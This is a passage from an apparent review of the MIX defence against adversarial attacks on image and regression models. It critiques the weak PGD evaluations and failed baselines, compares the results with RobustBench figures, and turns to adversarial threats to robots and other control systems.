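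The attack on CIFAR-10 may have been too weak. Fifty steps of PGD should reduce accuracy much more than one step. On MNIST they did, cutting the undefended network's accuracy to 0.06, compared with 0.32 after one step. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 0.44 after fifty steps and 0.45 after one, and the adversarially trained network even scored slightly higher under fifty steps than under one. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore weak evidence of how the defences would perform against a well-tuned attack.

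In a further test on ResNet-18, a deeper network, MIX scored 0.79 on clean photographs and 0.53 under PGD, while adversarial training scored 0.41 and 0.05. Arce and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training was unstable in this "unoptimized setup". An adversarially trained ResNet-18 in *RobustBench* has 89.76% accuracy on clean data and 74.41% under AutoAttack at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so MIX's advantage here comes from a baseline that failed to train.

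Well-tuned adversarial training now does considerably better than either baseline suggests. The best such model listed by Croce and colleagues for the same type of attack has 95.54% clean accuracy and 84.97% under AutoAttack, though it is a very large network. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined all 20 defended models in that category. They averaged 91.79% accuracy on clean images and 76.36% under attack, and their clean accuracy was on average 3.5 points below that of comparable undefended networks. MIX's 0.79 is not directly comparable with these figures because the attacks, and possibly the pixel scales, differ.

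### Attacks adapted to the defence

A defence can look strong because the test uses an attack that does not suit it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which recommends adapting attacks to the defence, using several different kinds, and checking that each has run long enough to find the best change it can. AutoAttack covers part of this checklist by combining four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, one that looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, and one that needs no gradients. In a large study that *RobustBench* cites, AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures reported in the original papers. *Auto-ART* (2026) adds checks for misleading gradients before the main tests and measures the size of changes in several ways.

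Arce and colleagues tested one-step and 50-step PGD, an attack on entropy, and Feng and colleagues' combined attack, all with the same measure of distance, but did not use AutoAttack. They claim that training on a distribution of attacks protects against "entirely different attack modalities". The evidence is limited, because all the test attacks follow the model's gradient, as the training attacks do, and MIX also trains on an entropy attack.

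PGD attacks MIX and OS50 directly, since the defended model is a single Bayesian network. The attacker must still average correctly over the network's parameters, which the code that Feng and colleagues corrected had failed to do. An attack adapted to the operation-time defences would also have to follow the gradient through the weights on the stored images. Arce and colleagues describe no such attack. If their attack followed only the gradient of the underlying network, the 0.81 measures how well the defence withstands an attack designed for a different system.

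The choice of attack can make a large difference to the measured accuracy. *Blending adversarial training and representation-conditional purification via aggregation improves adversarial robustness* (2023) discusses a system by Lin and colleagues that also tries to restore the original input before classifying it. The system's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 78.12% to 66.41% when Lin and colleagues repeated the test with an attack suited to random defences, one that averages the gradient over the system's randomness.

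The same paper gives a reason for optimism about operation-time defences. Its own system, CARSO, reconstructs several possible originals and classifies them with an adversarially trained network. CARSO kept 76.13% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack designed for randomised defences, against 73.71% for the best adversarial training alone, though its clean accuracy fell from 92.16% to 86.86%. A further check allowed the attack to change pixels by almost their full range. Accuracy dropped below 5%, as it should if the attack works. Arce and colleagues could run both checks on their own defence.

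### Predicting numbers

The framework also covers regression, where the MIX channel has only one kind of attack, aimed at raising the squared error. On the wine-quality data, PGD at $\varepsilon = 2$ increased the undefended model's typical error from 0.75 to 15.19. Adversarial training limited it to 6.46, MIX to 1.09 and NN50 to 0.90. The online operation-time defence had an error of 1.11 with or without the attack. It predicts by averaging over stored wines, so an attack can only change which wines get the most weight.

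California house prices were a harder test for the defences. Under PGD, MIX had a higher error than the undefended model, 0.52 against 0.43, and it was slightly worse on clean data. MIX did have a better NLL, and its error was lower under Feng and colleagues' attack, 0.63 against 0.76. NN50 reduced the PGD error only to 0.41, while raising the clean error from 0.20 to 0.33. Adversarial training had an error of 1.69, almost four times that of the undefended model, which again suggests a problem with how the baseline was trained.

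### From predictions to decisions and control

Arce and colleagues name robust decision-making as a crucial next step. Ríos Insua (2026) took up this subject in *Control theory and adversarial machine learning*, an invited talk in Prague on 27 April. He discussed robots, drones and automated vehicles that use machine learning to interpret their surroundings and choose what to do. An attacker who alters the inputs to a machine-learning component can change the system's actions. He presented problems and some solutions, mainly for social robots, and drew on research with six colleagues, including T. Guy and M. Karny.

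In June 2026, the programme of the Regional Statistics Conference in Malta included a talk called *Advances in Bayesian Adversarial Machine Learning*, about bringing Bayesian ideas to a field where game theory has dominated the design of attacks, defences and protected systems.

In control problems, a robot's action affects what it observes next, so an attacker can plan a series of small changes whose harm appears only later. The channel for a single input does not cover this. A defender would have to forecast the whole series and choose actions that remain good across the attacks that might be under way.
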